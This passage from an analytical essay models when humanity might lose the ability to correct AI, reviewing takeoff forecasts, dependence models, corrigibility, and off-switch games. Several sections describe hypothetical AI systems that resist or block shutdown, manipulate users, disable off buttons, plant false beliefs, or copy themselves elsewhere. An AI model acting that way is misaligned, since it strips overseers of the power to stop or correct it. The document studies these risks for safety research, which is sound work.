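The outcome also depends on what restores the political will to brake. Suppose voters support braking only once dependence passes their country's official limit. With the strict limit, this happens in year 3, half a year before the deadline, and dependence peaks at about 78 before returning to 50 around year 16. With the middle or loose limit, it happens in year 5 or year 7 respectively, which is too late. In the bottom row of the earlier table, the choice of limit appeared to make no difference when overshoot was allowed, because that row covered only what a government could do. Here the limit also determines when voters will support braking, so the choice greatly affects what the government will do.

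People can also try to raise governments' will deliberately. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay that recommended an international deal between the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The essay was written with the knowledge that Congress was gridlocked. Such a recommendation makes sense only if argument can change how willing governments are, so a model built for the people making it would treat persuasion as a control and governments' will as a state variable.

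A modeller who doesn't know how will changes over time can still use the bounds from the previous section, but they are very wide. The country has until year 3.5 if will is always sufficient, but it has already passed the point of no return if an opponent can withhold will for ever. Much of the disagreement about whether the world is past a soft point of no return may come from people assuming one of these extremes without noticing. A more useful estimate would need evidence on how long lost will has taken to return in comparable cases, and whether it returned before or after the damage became visible.

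## Which variables published models of AI development track

Few of the many published models of AI development were designed to find a point of no return. Most were designed to forecast what AI will be able to do or to work out how much to spend on making it safe. Whether a reader can still find a point of no return in such a model depends on its state variables, the choices it gives people, and whether it defines any state as a failure.

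### Takeoff models

Takeoff models forecast how quickly AI will improve once AI does much of the work of improving it. Their central variable is usually effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, puts this variable into a model of the whole economy. The economy invests in chips, in hardware and software research, and in ordinary capital. More effective compute lets AI perform more of the tasks that people used to do, output rises, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The state consists of the stocks of ordinary capital and computing equipment and the efficiency of hardware and software. The controls are how much to save and where to invest, which an imaginary planner chooses to maximise the present value of consumption. Expanding either kind of capital quickly costs extra,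 so the model has some of the inertia that DICE lacks. But no state counts as a failure, and outcomes are ranked only by the present value of consumption.

A modeller could add a safe set by limiting the share of tasks that AI performs. The earlier toy models instead measured dependence as the work that *only* AI can do. If AI drafts every contract in a country but the country's lawyers could take over again next week, the share is high and dependence is low. *GATE* lets users choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good. The second option makes automation hard to undo, but only because the user has assumed that the workers won't return.

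Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model tracks much the same variables. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and overall productivity as the inputs to three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

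That update introduced the AI Futures Model, the work of a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs. The model leaves out most of the economy and concentrates on software research inside a leading AI company. In simplified form, with $C$ for training compute, $S$ for software efficiency and $E$ for effective compute, its core is

$$E = C\,S, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = S^{\,1-\lambda} R.$$

Here $R$ is research effort and $\lambda$ sets how much harder each further improvement is to find. Research effort depends on how many experiments the company can run and on its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI contributes more to both as $E$ rises, which raises research effort further. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the one before.

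The model outputs dates for a series of milestones: an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff; then a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all of the company's human researchers; then AI that matches the top experts at virtually every intellectual task; and finally superintelligence.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published an even smaller model, whose only variable is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or 21 months. That puts the first milestone, the Automated Coder, in the spring of 2028. The model has no controls and no failure state, so it can't be used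 to compute a kernel.

A takeoff model's variables limit what it can forecast. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cut the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight and dropped research taste as a separate variable. The simpler model can still forecast when research will be automated, but not the acceleration that superhuman research taste might bring afterwards.

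The August update instead added the leading company's current training run. Better software does not improve a model that has already finished training, so two companies with the same compute and software can have AIs of different ability. The run therefore belongs in the state by the sufficiency test. Adding it made takeoff somewhat slower in the forecasts and let the group estimate the effect of a cut in compute.

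Forecast dates have moved considerably. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4 per cent. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Such updates don't change a kernel's boundary, but they imply that the world will reach it sooner.

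None of these models has a variable for human control. Two companies could have the same compute, software and training run but differ in how much control they have over their AI researchers. One can shut down and retrain its AI researchers at any time. The other's AI researchers have access to its security systems and could copy themselves to computers elsewhere. A takeoff model would give both companies the same forecast. That forecast may be right about when the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, but people might lose control a year before that date, a year after it or never.

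In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, let independent auditors check those disclosures, and shift much of the compute from capability research to customers and safety. This makes the allocation of compute a control variable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the stage at which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

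Larsen and Dean think the year of delay from the cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover by itself, and that people should use it to put a more lasting policy in place. They don't require that an intelligence explosion never happen. If the safe set did require that, a cap that only delays the explosion would leave the kernel empty. A takeoff model can help estimate the length of the delay, but it can't be used to judge whether a year is enough, because that depends on what people achieve in the meantime, which no state variable records.

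### Growth, risk and races

Economists have models that include a variable for at least part of what people achieve. Charles Jones, and later Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, studied how a society should trade consumption against safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies this question to a model of an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

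The main state variables are the level of AI capability and the stock of safety knowledge. A regulator limits the total value of the services that customers may lose, so the amount still unspent belongs to the state as well. The control is the division of compute. Failure is a catastrophe that strikes at random at a rate $h(t)$, the hazard, which safety knowledge reduces. The probability that it strikes at some point is

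$$P = 1 - e^{-\int h(t)\,dt}.$$

In such a model, delay can do harm as well as good. If the company moves compute from capability research to safety research, safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability arrives, but the world is also exposed for longer to whatever hazard remains at each level of capability. Taking the compute from customers avoids the longer exposure but reduces the services they receive. Gan finds that the company should take compute only from customers if finishing the takeoff would raise their services enough, and that otherwise it should take some from capability research too.

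In the baseline, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent or, if the starting risk is lower, from 25 to 14 per cent. Although the first drop is much larger in percentage points, the total hazard falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

As long as the hazard is above zero, no policy can guarantee safety, so the strict viability kernel is empty, but the probabilistic kernel can still be used. In the more dangerous case, none of the rules that Gan tested at the baseline budget gets the risk below about 50 per cent. The world therefore starts inside the kernel if the highest acceptable risk is 60 per cent, but at 40 per cent it starts outside unless the regulator lets customers lose more or somebody finds a better rule.

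A growth-and-risk model can yield a point of no return for a chosen level of risk, but it can't describe conditions near that point because the hazard rate combines everything that might go wrong into one number. A 2 per cent annual hazard could mean that people have firm control over AI systems that are occasionally dangerous, or that they have hardly any control over systems that usually behave well. The model doesn't distinguish between these cases, although only the first would be safe by the standard of institutional control.

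A model of one company and one regulator leaves out rivalry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model it as a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much caution to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's caution determines the chance of disaster. The race is a single round, so no state changes over time and there is no moment after which caution comes too late. A viability model based on this idea would have to repeat the round and track what carries over, such as each team's lead. The pruning rule would then treat the other teams' choices as the opponent's moves.

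### Human capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track how much people can still do for themselves, which the other models leave out. Their model has two state variables, both between 0 and 1. Capability, $H$, is how well people can do a set of tasks unaided. Delegation, $D$, is the share of those tasks they hand to AI.

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

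$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)\,D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

In the first equation, people learn at rate $\alpha$, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01, allows them to start again from nothing. They forget at rate $\beta$ in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, a fixed parameter $K$, is greater than people's own. It also grows through social pressure of strength $\delta$, since people copy each other.

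A society can settle in one of two states. In the autonomous state, people keep their full capability and delegate nothing ($H=1$, $D=0$). In the dependent state, they delegate everything and can do nothing ($H=0$, $D=1$). The dependent state is always stable, meaning that a society returns to it after a small disturbance. The autonomous state is stable as long as $K$ is below 1.

Between them lies a tipping state, and the boundary that runs through it separates the societies that end up autonomous from those that end up dependent. With the paper's baseline rates ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$), solving the two equations puts the tipping state here:

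| AI capability $K$ | Human capability at the tipping state | Delegation at the tipping state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

As AI improves, the tipping state moves closer to the autonomous state, so smaller and smaller disturbances can push a society over the boundary. At $K=1$ the two states meet, and the autonomous state stops being stable.

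#### The threshold at 0.85

The paper's main result is a threshold at about $K = 0.85$, beyond which human capability collapses. The threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people with random fluctuations, in which the AI is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. In the equations alone, the autonomous state survives until $K$ reaches 1. After 200 steps of the simulation, average human capability is above 0.80 if $K$ is below 0.80. It is 0.59 at $K = 0.85$, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The steepest part of the drop is between $K = 0.82$ and 0.92, depending on the other parameters.

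The simulated people all start with capability near 0.8 and delegation near 0.1. A society that started closer to full autonomy would be further from the boundary and could withstand a more capable AI. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the AI. It also depends on scope, the share of tasks that AI can take over. Park and colleagues set scope at 0.7 in the simulations, but it appears in neither equation.

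A real system's position on this scale is its average score on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, with each score divided by an expert human's and capped at 1. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets 0.86, just over the threshold, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. If a disputed bar exam result is corrected, GPT-4 drops to 0.83, below the threshold.

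Exam scores are a weak measure of what people would delegate to AI. A system can pass a medical exam and still be unable to run a clinic, so, as the paper acknowledges, its figures may be too high. The cap at 1 causes the opposite error, because an AI that does research beyond any human expert scores the same as one that only matches experts at multiple choice. The scale stops at $K = 1$, where the equations lose the autonomous state and the model's behaviour changes most.

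Even with a perfect measure, crossing 0.85 would not be a point of no return. $K$ is a parameter, and changing it alters where a society is heading but not its current state. On the day GPT-4 came out, hardly anyone had delegated anything to it. The model implies that a society like the simulated one will drift towards dependence *if nobody intervenes*, and people could still do so while it drifts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that $K$ should change over time and expect that this would speed up the drift. By their own figures, $K$ rose from 0.57 to 0.96 in about two years, which is far too fast for a parameter in a model of long-run dependence.

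#### The evidence

The main empirical test uses PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the model to 102 data points, mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation. Two simpler models fit slightly better but need 16 and 30 parameters. Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has a lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. Its BIC is 521, against 547 and 541 for the other two.

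That comparison may be unfair. Three shared parameters can't give Finland and Indonesia different scores in 2003, so each country's curve presumably starts from its own first result. If so, the starting points explain much of the fit, because scores differ far more between countries than they change within one. The paper counts such starting points as parameters in the exponential model but apparently not in its own model. Counting them there would add fifteen parameters, which would raise that model's BIC by about 69 and rank it below both rival models.

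Many other factors could affect PISA scores, including the pandemic and changes in curricula and in who sits the test. Park and colleagues reply that the average had already fallen from 500 to 489 by 2018, before the pandemic, and that scores fell more steeply in countries with more internet use. They accept that this doesn't establish causation. Internet adoption is also a poor proxy for delegation to AI, because chatbots that could do a pupil's homework didn't exist for nearly all of those years.

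More importantly, the fit provides no evidence for the threshold, because it uses only the first equation, which does not contain $K$. Nor do the forgetting rates that the paper takes from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots. For instance, after four sessions with unrestricted access to GPT-4, students did 17 per cent worse in later exams without it. Each rate comes from a single number, so the equation was bound to reproduce that number. The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports its decay rates and not its thresholds, and it calls 0.85 a hypothesis.

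#### Is dependence irreversible?

Park and colleagues also conclude that dependence is practically irreversible. Starting from zero capability and with all AI removed, they write, people would need about 2,000 time units to get back to $H = 0.5$. This is $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, the time it would take at the initial speed of learning. But learning speeds up as soon as people know something. At $H = 0.1$ it is already ten times as fast as at zero. With $D = 0$, the first equation has an exact solution:

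$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln \frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx \frac{4.6}{\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, that is 92 time units, not 2,000. Elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8, almost exactly what the equation gives when $H$ starts at 0.01.

Under full delegation, capability takes 154 time units to fall from 1 to 0.01, which is longer than the recovery to 0.5 takes, although the paper describes recovery as orders of magnitude slower than the original loss. If the rates from the PISA fit are taken as annual, ten years of total delegation reduce capability from 0.64 to about 0.61, and about eight years without AI restore it. The equations therefore don't support the paper's statement that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. At those rates, recovery would take centuries only after a total loss, which would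 itself take about a thousand years.

Whether there is a trap depends on what determines delegation, $D$. If a law can set delegation directly, then delegation is a control. A government can set it to zero and wait, so society can recover from any state and the capture basin is the entire state space. If people's adoption decisions drive delegation, as in the second equation, then delegation is a state variable. A society that has crossed the boundary then slides into dependence and stays there, because people with no skills see no reason to stop delegating.

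Real laws probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose people already delegate everything, their capability $H$ starts at 1, and the safe set is $H \ge 0.5$. If nobody acts, capability falls below 0.5 after 23 time units. A government that can set delegation at will can wait until then, but one that can cut it by only two percentage points per time unit has to begin by time 9, when capability is still about 0.76, because people go on forgetting while the cuts take effect. If it begins later, capability falls below 0.5 but eventually recovers.

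The paper's own policy simulations assume a weaker intervention, in which people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. At $K = 0.9$, requiring this for 20 per cent of tasks leaves human capability at 0.31, which is 92 per cent higher than the 0.16 that remains with no intervention. Requiring it for 40 per cent of tasks leaves capability at 0.53. The equations imply a stricter limit than the simulations, because at the baseline rates people keep half their capability in the long run only if delegation stays below about 46 per cent.

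The model also combines many skills into a single capability variable. In an extension with two skills, people who hand one to AI can put the time into the other, and their total capability rises slightly. Once AI can do both, people's capability in both collapses. Even a vector of skills would describe only what people can do without AI, which is just part of being in control of it. For example, engineers' ability to run a power grid by hand helps little if they can't remove the AI system from the grid.

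### A viability model of a single agent

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) explicitly uses viability theory and includes the ability to stop an AI, but its subject is much narrower than the AI transition. It is about how an AI agent, such as one that approves payments for a bank, may become unsafe as its behaviour drifts, even if it has permission for everything it does.

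The state has seven components, which describe the agent's recent transactions and use of software tools, how far both have drifted from normal, how differently it treats groups of customers, how stable it is, and the alarm thresholds currently in force. The safe set contains the states in which drift, unequal treatment and instability are all within their limits. The available controls are tightening the thresholds, which the system may never loosen again, and stopping the agent.

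For each limit, the model computes a margin that is 1 when there is no problem and 0 at the edge. A weighted average of the margins gives an overall index:

$$VI = 0.5\,d_{\text{drift}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{stability}}$$

The system fits a straight line to the last 50 values and predicts when the index will reach zero. Because the index is an average, it can stay above zero after the agent has breached one limit. If drift is 20 per cent over its threshold and the other two margins are 0.8, the index is still 0.30. If it is falling by 0.01 per step, the forecast puts the breach 30 steps away, although the agent has already left the safe set. Marín and Chaudhary recognise this problem and also check each limit separately. They describe the forecast as conservative, but in cases like this one it isn't, because the warning comes after the breach.

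Their proof that the viability kernel is never empty relies on the stop button, which is available in every state by definition. They say the idea that tightening alone could keep a drifting agent within its limits is a hypothesis that still needs testing. If stopping the agent counts as safe, every state in the safe set is also in the kernel, so the point of no return can't come before the breach.

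| Family | State variables | Controls | Failure | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Compute, software efficiency, sometimes capital | Investment or caps on compute | None | No, only dates for capabilities |
| Growth and risk | AI capability, safety knowledge, remaining budget | Division of compute | Random catastrophe | For a chosen level of risk |
| Race | None that change over time | Each team's caution | Disaster caused by the winner's AI | No |
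| Capability and delegation | Human capability, delegation | None, or limits on delegation | Capability below a chosen level | Yes, given what law can do to delegation |
| Single agent | One agent's behaviour and thresholds | Tighter thresholds or stopping | Breaking any of three limits | Never before the breach |

It is reasonable to assume a working stop button for one payments agent, because the bank can switch the agent off and have its staff approve payments for a few days. Making the same assumption about AI systems that do most of a country's critical work presupposes that people can still stop them. The systems might have found ways around the button, or it might work but cause so much disruption that nobody dares to press it, because too few people are left who can do the work. A model of the transition would have to let both the button's effectiveness and the disruption from pressing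 it change with the state, and the variables in Park and colleagues' model could help to determine that disruption.

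## The safe set as people's ability to correct AI systems

One definition of the safe set is all states in which people have correctability, the practical ability to change, stop or replace AI systems and to undo what those systems have done. This ability is practical only if people could live with the result of stopping the systems.

Correctability concerns what people could do, so a record of what happened doesn't reveal it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. Under one policy they consider, the chatbot manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. Every user therefore gets the outcome they want, whether that is stopping or continuing. A log of these outcomes would look perfect, even though a user who simply wanted the chatbot to obey could not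 get it to.

Bad outcomes are also poor evidence of whether people can correct an AI system. If a system makes an expensive mistake and the staff find and reverse it the same afternoon, correctability is intact. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that losing control doesn't automatically cause harm. A thermostat can break in mild weather without anyone freezing. A model of correctability therefore has to determine what would happen if people tried to change course, including in worlds where they never try.

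### Correctability as a constraint

Let $G$ be a list of goals that people might come to have for AI systems. For each goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the states in which the systems act in line with it. The capture basin of $C_g$, the states from which people can get there, needs a deadline $T$ and a limit on cost $B$, because a correction that comes too late or ruins the country is of little use. The safe set consists of the states that lie in every one of these basins:

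$$K_{\text{corr}} = \bigcap_{g \in G} \mathrm{Capt}_U^{\,T,B}(C_g)$$

The policy can differ from goal to goal, and people don't have to want any of the goals now. Adding a goal to the list can only shrink the safe set, while a later deadline or a higher cost limit can only enlarge it.

For example, in the earlier dependence model, the country starts at a dependence of 20 and adds 10 points a year. Suppose that any correction means taking the AI systems offline for a while, which stops the work that depends on them. The disruption is dependence multiplied by months offline, and the most that people can bear is 150, which is half of all critical work stopped for three months. The deadline is a year, so only the disruption matters here.

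| Correction | Months offline | Affordable up to a dependence of | Year the option disappears | Last year to brake, constant brakes | Last year to brake, shrinking brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a rule the systems follow | 1 | 100 | Never | None | None |
| Switch to another developer's systems | 2 | 75 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Rebuild the systems from scratch | 3 | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |

With all three goals on the list, the safe set is every state with dependence of 50 or less, and the country leaves it in year 3. Nothing visible happens at that point, and the AI systems may be doing exactly what people want. People have lost only an option they weren't using, but under this definition that loss is already a breach, while under the other definitions of safety a breach is an event such as a takeover.

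The kernel ends even earlier, in year 2 or year 1.3. Rebuilding the systems doesn't reduce dependence, so a country that can rebuild them once may be unable to do so again. To stay correctable, it has to keep dependence from growing past 50, which takes time. The gap between the kernel and the safe set would disappear if pursuing the goal also preserved the ability to pursue it. For example, if the only goal on the list were to reduce dependence, a country could stay inside the basin by continuing to reduce it.

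The modeler has to justify the list of goals as well as the deadline, because a list of every conceivable goal leaves the safe set empty. If the list included managing without AI altogether, the country would start outside the safe set, since even with constant brakes it would need almost five and a half years to bring dependence down to zero.

### Setting and getting goals

A formula that includes a list of goals still leaves out what people need to achieve them. Chin and colleagues try to identify those needs. Most writing on loss of control concerns control over the AI systems themselves, and Chin and colleagues complain that it rarely explains what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, don't count.

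On this account, power over other things matters only as a means for people to get what they want. For example, a farmer with a large harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms the courts. They might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control. Each suggests state variables that a model of correctability would need.

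| Requirement | Example of failure | State variables |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and re-setting goals | A deadlocked parliament can't pass a bill | Time needed to reach a decision; cost of abandoning existing AI systems |
| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Reviewers approve an AI system's work without reading it | Share of AI activity that people can see; quality of review; reliability of off switches |
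| Enough variety of response | An air defence can stop any one missile but not a thousand at once | Staff and backup capacity, relative to the amount and speed of AI activity |
| Aligned subsystems | A delivery driver steals the cargo | How far AI systems, and the organisations running them, pursue the goals they receive |

The control loop can fail even when it looks thorough. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that had reportedly come from a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later without approval. A model that tracked only whether a human was in the loop would have classified this as oversight.

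Variety, a concept from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, here means the range and amount of response available. Under his law of requisite variety, a system needs enough variety to match the disturbances it faces. Klarna, a payments company, lacked this variety when it used AI for customer service. Its AI assistant reportedly did the work of 700 agents and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. But service on unusual cases got much worse, and the company went back to hiring people, which it could do because people were still available to hire. Park and colleagues' human capability variable covers part of the variety needed, and a takeoff model could supply the speed of AI activity.

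The table lists more variables than a grid can handle, but some of them combine. The control loop, for example, mostly adds delays:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le T$$

If people need two months to notice a problem, six to agree on a response and three to carry it out, they take eleven months and meet a twelve-month deadline. If growth in AI activity doubles the time they need to notice, then even though every off switch still works, they take thirteen months and miss the deadline.

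Chin and colleagues also argue that control is a matter of degree and depends on who holds it and at what level. In their example, if four of the *Titanic*'s compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably still reached New York. With five flooded, they lost the ship, but some of the passengers kept control of a higher goal, getting to America alive. A safe set should therefore be labelled with whose ability it describes and for which goals. A modeller can allow for degrees by reporting how much of the list remains achievable. In the dependence example, people have three options until year 3, two until year 5.5 and one after that.

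This definition counts people as in control if they set only plausible goals and have the means to achieve them reliably. It therefore has a gap, because a population that stops asking for anything AI systems won't provide still counts as in control. Chin and colleagues do treat it as a failure when people drift towards goals that conflict with their higher ones, but those higher goals can drift too. The fixed list $G$ avoids this problem because it can include goals that people no longer have, but somebody has to write the list.

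### Corrigibility

The older formal work starts from the AI system. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or switch it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve its creators' ability to correct it, so any new systems it builds must be corrigible too.

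An AI system pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of that goal if it keeps pursuing it, so it has a reason to resist correction. Soares and colleagues study this problem in a model with a shutdown button. The system acts, people either press the button or don't, and the system acts again. It gets its normal reward if nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does.

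Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the system, that people will press the shutdown button with probability one half, and that blocking the button carries a penalty of 1. If shutting down is worth 4, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average and blocking it is worth 9, so the system blocks it. If shutting down is worth 15, leaving the button alone is worth 12.5, but making sure that somebody presses it is worth 15. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might deliberately do harm to get itself switched off. If shutting down is worth between 8 and 10, the system gains nothing by interfering, but at any value below 10 it would still block the button if there were no penalty. It is indifferent to whether anybody presses the button only when shutting down is worth exactly 10. But an indifferent system has no reason to keep the button working, or to avoid building other systems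 that lack one. None of the designs in their paper met all of its requirements.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to construct goals that don't reward a system for avoiding updates or shutdown. Training scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected all updates, so avoiding an update earns no extra reward. In tests on navigation puzzles and code-writing language models, systems with these goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and they still performed well when no update came.

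A modeller who followed this approach would put a state in the safe set if every AI system capable of resisting correction is corrigible. That adds a state variable, the systems' disposition, which people can't observe directly. But a corrigible system isn't always correctable. People may be unable to switch off even a perfectly corrigible system if it runs the power grid, because the blackout would do too much harm. They may also find it easy to correct a system that has no inclination to accept correction, because it is weak. Soares and colleagues noted in 2015 that people could stop the AI systems of the time and modify them as they liked. Correctability depends more on the systems' disposition as they become more capable.

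### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason why a system might want to keep its off switch. A robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the robot learns from the human's decision.

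Human error changes the answer. Suppose the robot thinks the action will bring a benefit $W$ with probability $1-p$ and a harm $L$ with probability $p$, and that on average it looks worth doing. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is at least as good as going ahead when

$$e \le \frac{pL}{pL + (1-p)W}.$$

With a benefit of 10, a harm of 20 and a 20 per cent chance of harm, the robot defers to anyone who errs less than a third of the time. If it estimates the chance of harm at 1 per cent, it defers only to someone who errs less than 2 per cent of the time.

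Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Here the safe set contains the states in which AI systems are uncertain enough, given how often people err, to leave the off switch alone. The state variables are the systems' uncertainty and the quality of human judgement. The off-switch game has a single round, but if an AI system learns over time, its uncertainty falls and the world can leave the safe set without anyone doing anything wrong. For example, if the system's estimate of the chance of harm starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, then just before year 2 it stops deferring to a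 human who errs one time in ten.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because such a robot would be of little use. The result also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

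### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt include the human in the definition. They call an AI system shutdown instructable if three conditions hold:

- **Obedience.** The system shuts down if the person asks. The formal condition is $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where $H=0$ is the request and $S=0$ is the shutdown. The "do" means that the modeller inserts the request by hand, so the condition covers requests that the person would never actually make.
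- **Vigilance.** The person asks for a shutdown whenever they should expect to be worse off if the system continues.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

Together these conditions guarantee that the person does at least as well as the neutral level. Without the caution condition, a perfectly obedient system could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person would never ask it to shut down. Caution plays the same role as the cost limit $B$ in the formula for $K_{\text{corr}}$.

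Carey and Everitt also formalise a test similar to the list of goals. A system is non-obstructive if, when the person's goals change and their behaviour changes accordingly, they still do at least as well with the system as they would by shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to passing this test for every change of goal that leaves the person vigilant. The manipulative chatbot fails the test because it can't satisfy a user who wants it to obey.

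The non-obstruction test doesn't require caution. If a shutdown would leave people at −40, a system that leaves them at −30 passes. As people depend more on the system, a shutdown becomes worse and the test becomes easier to pass. A modeller who used this test alone could conclude that a country becomes safer as it becomes less able to manage without AI.

All three conditions belong in the safe set, but vigilance and caution are hard to apply because both depend on what is really good for the person. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who could calculate this could build an AI to pursue it directly, and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan in front of the person.

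### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many different goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal $g$, let $V_h(g)$ be the probability that person $h$ would achieve it if they tried, given their limited information and reasoning and the behaviour of everyone else, including the AI. With the settings from their experiment, the person's power in bits is

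$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(g)^2.$$

Someone who can choose freely between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while someone with four possible goals and a 50% chance of achieving whichever they pick has $\log_2\left(4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right) = 0$ bits. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable outcomes, and Chin and colleagues also require reliability.

Heitzig and Potham in effect add up $1/X_h$ across people, where $X_h$ is the sum inside the logarithm, and try to keep the total low. Reducing one person from two certain options to one raises the total by a half. No gain to another person who already has two options can make up for this, since that person contributes at most a half to begin with, so the measure protects a person's last choice against any such gain.

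Heitzig and Potham intend this measure as a goal for AI systems. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot that maximised it fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped out of the human's way without knowing where the human wanted to go. A modeller could also define a safe set as the states in which everybody has at least a certain number of bits on this measure.

Such a set would include worlds in which people can't correct the AI. According to the paper's analysis, a robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button, and might disable the pause button too if it considered itself very empowering. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's total power, but it clearly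 is undesirable if people should be able to correct the AI. Suppose that people can achieve any of 64 goals with an AI's help but only four without it. They have six bits of power while the AI cooperates and two if it stops. With a threshold of four bits, they are therefore safe only while the AI keeps cooperating.

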